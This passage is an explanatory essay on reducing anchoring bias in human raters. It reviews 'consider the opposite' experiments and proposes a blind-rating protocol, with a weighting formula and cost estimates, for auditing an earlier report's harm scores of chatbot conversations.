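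Wilson and colleagues found that a prize for the best estimate did not reduce anchoring, and Beck and colleagues found that a bonus did not make annotators more accurate. Simmons and colleagues showed that extra effort helps mainly when people know which way to adjust, and a rater looking at a suggested score usually doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

Considering the opposite is a more specific task, in which people think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers who did not know they were in an experiment. A man brought in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent, gave either 2,800 or 5,000 marks as the price he thought it should sell for, and asked what it was really worth. Before asking half of the experts for their estimate, he mentioned that a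 friend considered his figure too high (or too low) and asked for reasons why the figure might be wrong.

Without that question, experts who had heard the high figure valued the car at 1,043 marks more than those who had heard the low one. With it, the gap was 347 marks, and the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16. But the question also told the experts that someone else disagreed with the figure, and in which direction. Some of them may have responded to the friend's opinion rather than to their own reasons.

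The paper's second experiment avoided this problem. In it, 31 students estimated how likely certain political events were, after comparing each probability with 20% or 80%. The students believed that these numbers had been chosen at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none.

The arguments shifted estimates in the direction they supported, whichever anchor the students had seen, and the overall gap between high and low anchors did not change significantly. Reasons seem to have a separate effect, which cancels the anchor's only if it is opposite and about equally strong. In this experiment the reasons had the stronger effect, so students who argued against a high anchor gave lower estimates than students who argued against a low one. With about ten students in each group, the size of this reversal is uncertain,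 but it shows how the technique could overcorrect. Mussweiler and colleagues caution that the technique can distort a judgement that was accurate to begin with.

In the largest direct test, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020, *Designing to Debias*) asked 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom to rate an employee's performance from 0 to 100 and to set a maximum number of days for answering emails from the public. Each person saw a high or low anchor, and some also had to give two reasons why the anchor was inappropriate.

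| Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | No reasons | Two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rating (points) | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Time to answer emails (days) | 20.0 | 13.8 |

In Nagtegaal and colleagues' study, giving two reasons cut the gap by almost half for performance ratings and by almost a third for emails. The performance task resembles an audit because last year's rating is a typical prior figure. But the instructions told people whether the anchor was too high or too low, and knowing the direction can reduce anchoring by itself, as it did for the students Simmons and colleagues tested. Nagtegaal and colleagues had no group that learned the direction without giving reasons, so their results don't show how much the reasons contributed.

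That is a serious limit in practice, because an auditor who knew that last year's figure was too high would hardly need the technique. She can avoid this by giving one reason the figure may be too high and one reason it may be too low, though none of these experiments tested that version. She should also give only a few reasons. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two because people who struggle to produce a long list may conclude that the anchor was right.

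Results in business are weaker. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports that people who considered the opposite after seeing a high past score gave a supplier a lower score for cost (5.75 instead of 6.21) but about the same score for service. Even the difference in cost scores would narrowly miss significance in a standard two-sided test.

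Considering the opposite may also work for a reason that has little to do with anchors. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, suggests that people who have thought of reasons on both sides may split the difference, or may become less certain and choose an answer nearer the middle of the scale. Either response would make high and low anchors look less powerful, but it would also pull a correct severity score of 10 towards the middle. Before adopting the technique, a safety team should test it on items where the suggested score is extreme and correct.

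Asking people to justify their own score is less promising. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite research in which having to justify a decision made politicians worse at using information, and another study in which teaching public servants about bias did not overcome anchoring. Raters can easily justify a score that the anchor has already influenced, since they only have to list the evidence for it. If a form asks for reasons, it should ask for them whether the rater accepts or rejects the suggestion. If only rejections require reasons, accepting is easier, as with the typing requirement that led Beck and colleagues' annotators to leave more errors uncorrected.

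### A protocol for a safety audit

Sometimes an audit team has to take an earlier report into account. Suppose the report scored 200 chatbot conversations for harm from 1 to 10, and the developer must act on any score of 7 or more. The team auditing those conversations has a coordinator, two raters and a senior reviewer, and only the coordinator has read the report. Even if the report's overall conclusion is already public, the coordinator can hide the individual scores from the rest of the team.

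1. The coordinator gives the others the conversations and any factual evidence from the report, but removes its scores and conclusions. The coordinator never scores anything.
2. The raters and the senior reviewer practise on conversations from outside the 200 and agree on a sample answer for each part of the scale.
3. Each rater scores 100 conversations blind, plus 25 that the coordinator picks at random from the other rater's share. This gives 50 conversations two blind ratings. The raters don't know which ones.
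4. The coordinator compares the blind ratings with the report's scores. If any two scores for a conversation differ by 2 points or more, or fall on different sides of the line at 7, the senior reviewer also rates it blind. She knows that the scores conflict, but not what they are.
5. If the blind ratings still differ by 2 points or more, or fall on different sides of the line, the three discuss the conversation. Only now does the coordinator reveal the report's score and reasoning. Before anyone speaks, each person writes down one reason why that score may be too high and one why it may be too low.

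The report's score then enters the result by formula. The 50 conversations with two blind ratings allow the team to estimate how much weight it deserves:

E = variance of (first blind rating − second blind rating) ÷ 2

A = variance of (blind rating − report's score) − E

E is the error variance of one blind rating, and A is the error variance of the report's score. If the first variance is 2 and the second is 3, then E is 1 and A is 2. When a conversation has k blind ratings, the best weight for the report's score is (E ÷ k) ÷ (E ÷ k + A), which is a third for one rating and a fifth for two. For example, if the report gave a conversation a 3 and the blind ratings are 6 and 5, the final score is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 5.0.

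These estimates are rough, since with 50 pairs the figure for E will typically be off by about a fifth. They also assume that the raters and the report make independent errors. A constant bias doesn't change the variance, so a report that scored every conversation two points too low could still appear accurate. The coordinator should therefore first compare the report's average score with the average blind rating. If the report's scores are clearly lower, the team should leave them out of the formula and try to find out why. The team should never use the formula to clear a conversation that the blind ratings place at 7 or above.

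The log should record every blind rating and when the rater entered it, when each person first saw the report's score, and any revised score beside the original. Anyone who revises a score should record the fact or argument that changed their mind. If most revisions move towards the report's score and few come with a new fact or argument, the discussions are probably spreading the anchoring effect.

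The cost depends mainly on how long each rating takes. In Akter and colleagues' study, analysts working unaided spent a little over six minutes on each school plan, so six minutes per conversation is a reasonable starting assumption. The other times in the table are also assumptions.

| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Removing scores from the evidence (200 × 2 minutes) | 7 |
| Practice and agreeing on the scale (3 people × 1 hour) | 3 |
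| First blind ratings (200 × 6 minutes) | 20 |
| Second blind ratings (50 × 6 minutes) | 5 |
| Senior reviewer's blind ratings (60 × 6 minutes) | 6 |
| Discussions (20 × 15 minutes × 3 people) | 15 |
| Calculating weights and checking the log | 4 |
| **Total** | **60** |

One person who read each conversation with the report's score on the screen would need about 20 hours, so the protocol takes roughly three times as many hours of work. The estimate of 60 disputed conversations is close to the average in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, where people and AI disagreed on about a third of cases and a tie-breaker was needed. The senior reviewer would need 4 hours at the lowest disagreement rate they found and 10 hours at the highest. Each extra minute per rating adds about 5 hours to the total.

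Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole. The blind ratings have the best evidence, while the written reasons take little effort but may not help. A team that has to save time should first replace the discussions with the median blind rating, because each discussion takes 45 minutes of people's time. It should keep all 50 of the second ratings, which take only 5 hours in total. Without them, the team couldn't estimate how much weight the report deserves and would have little chance of noticing when a rater and the report had made the same mistake.
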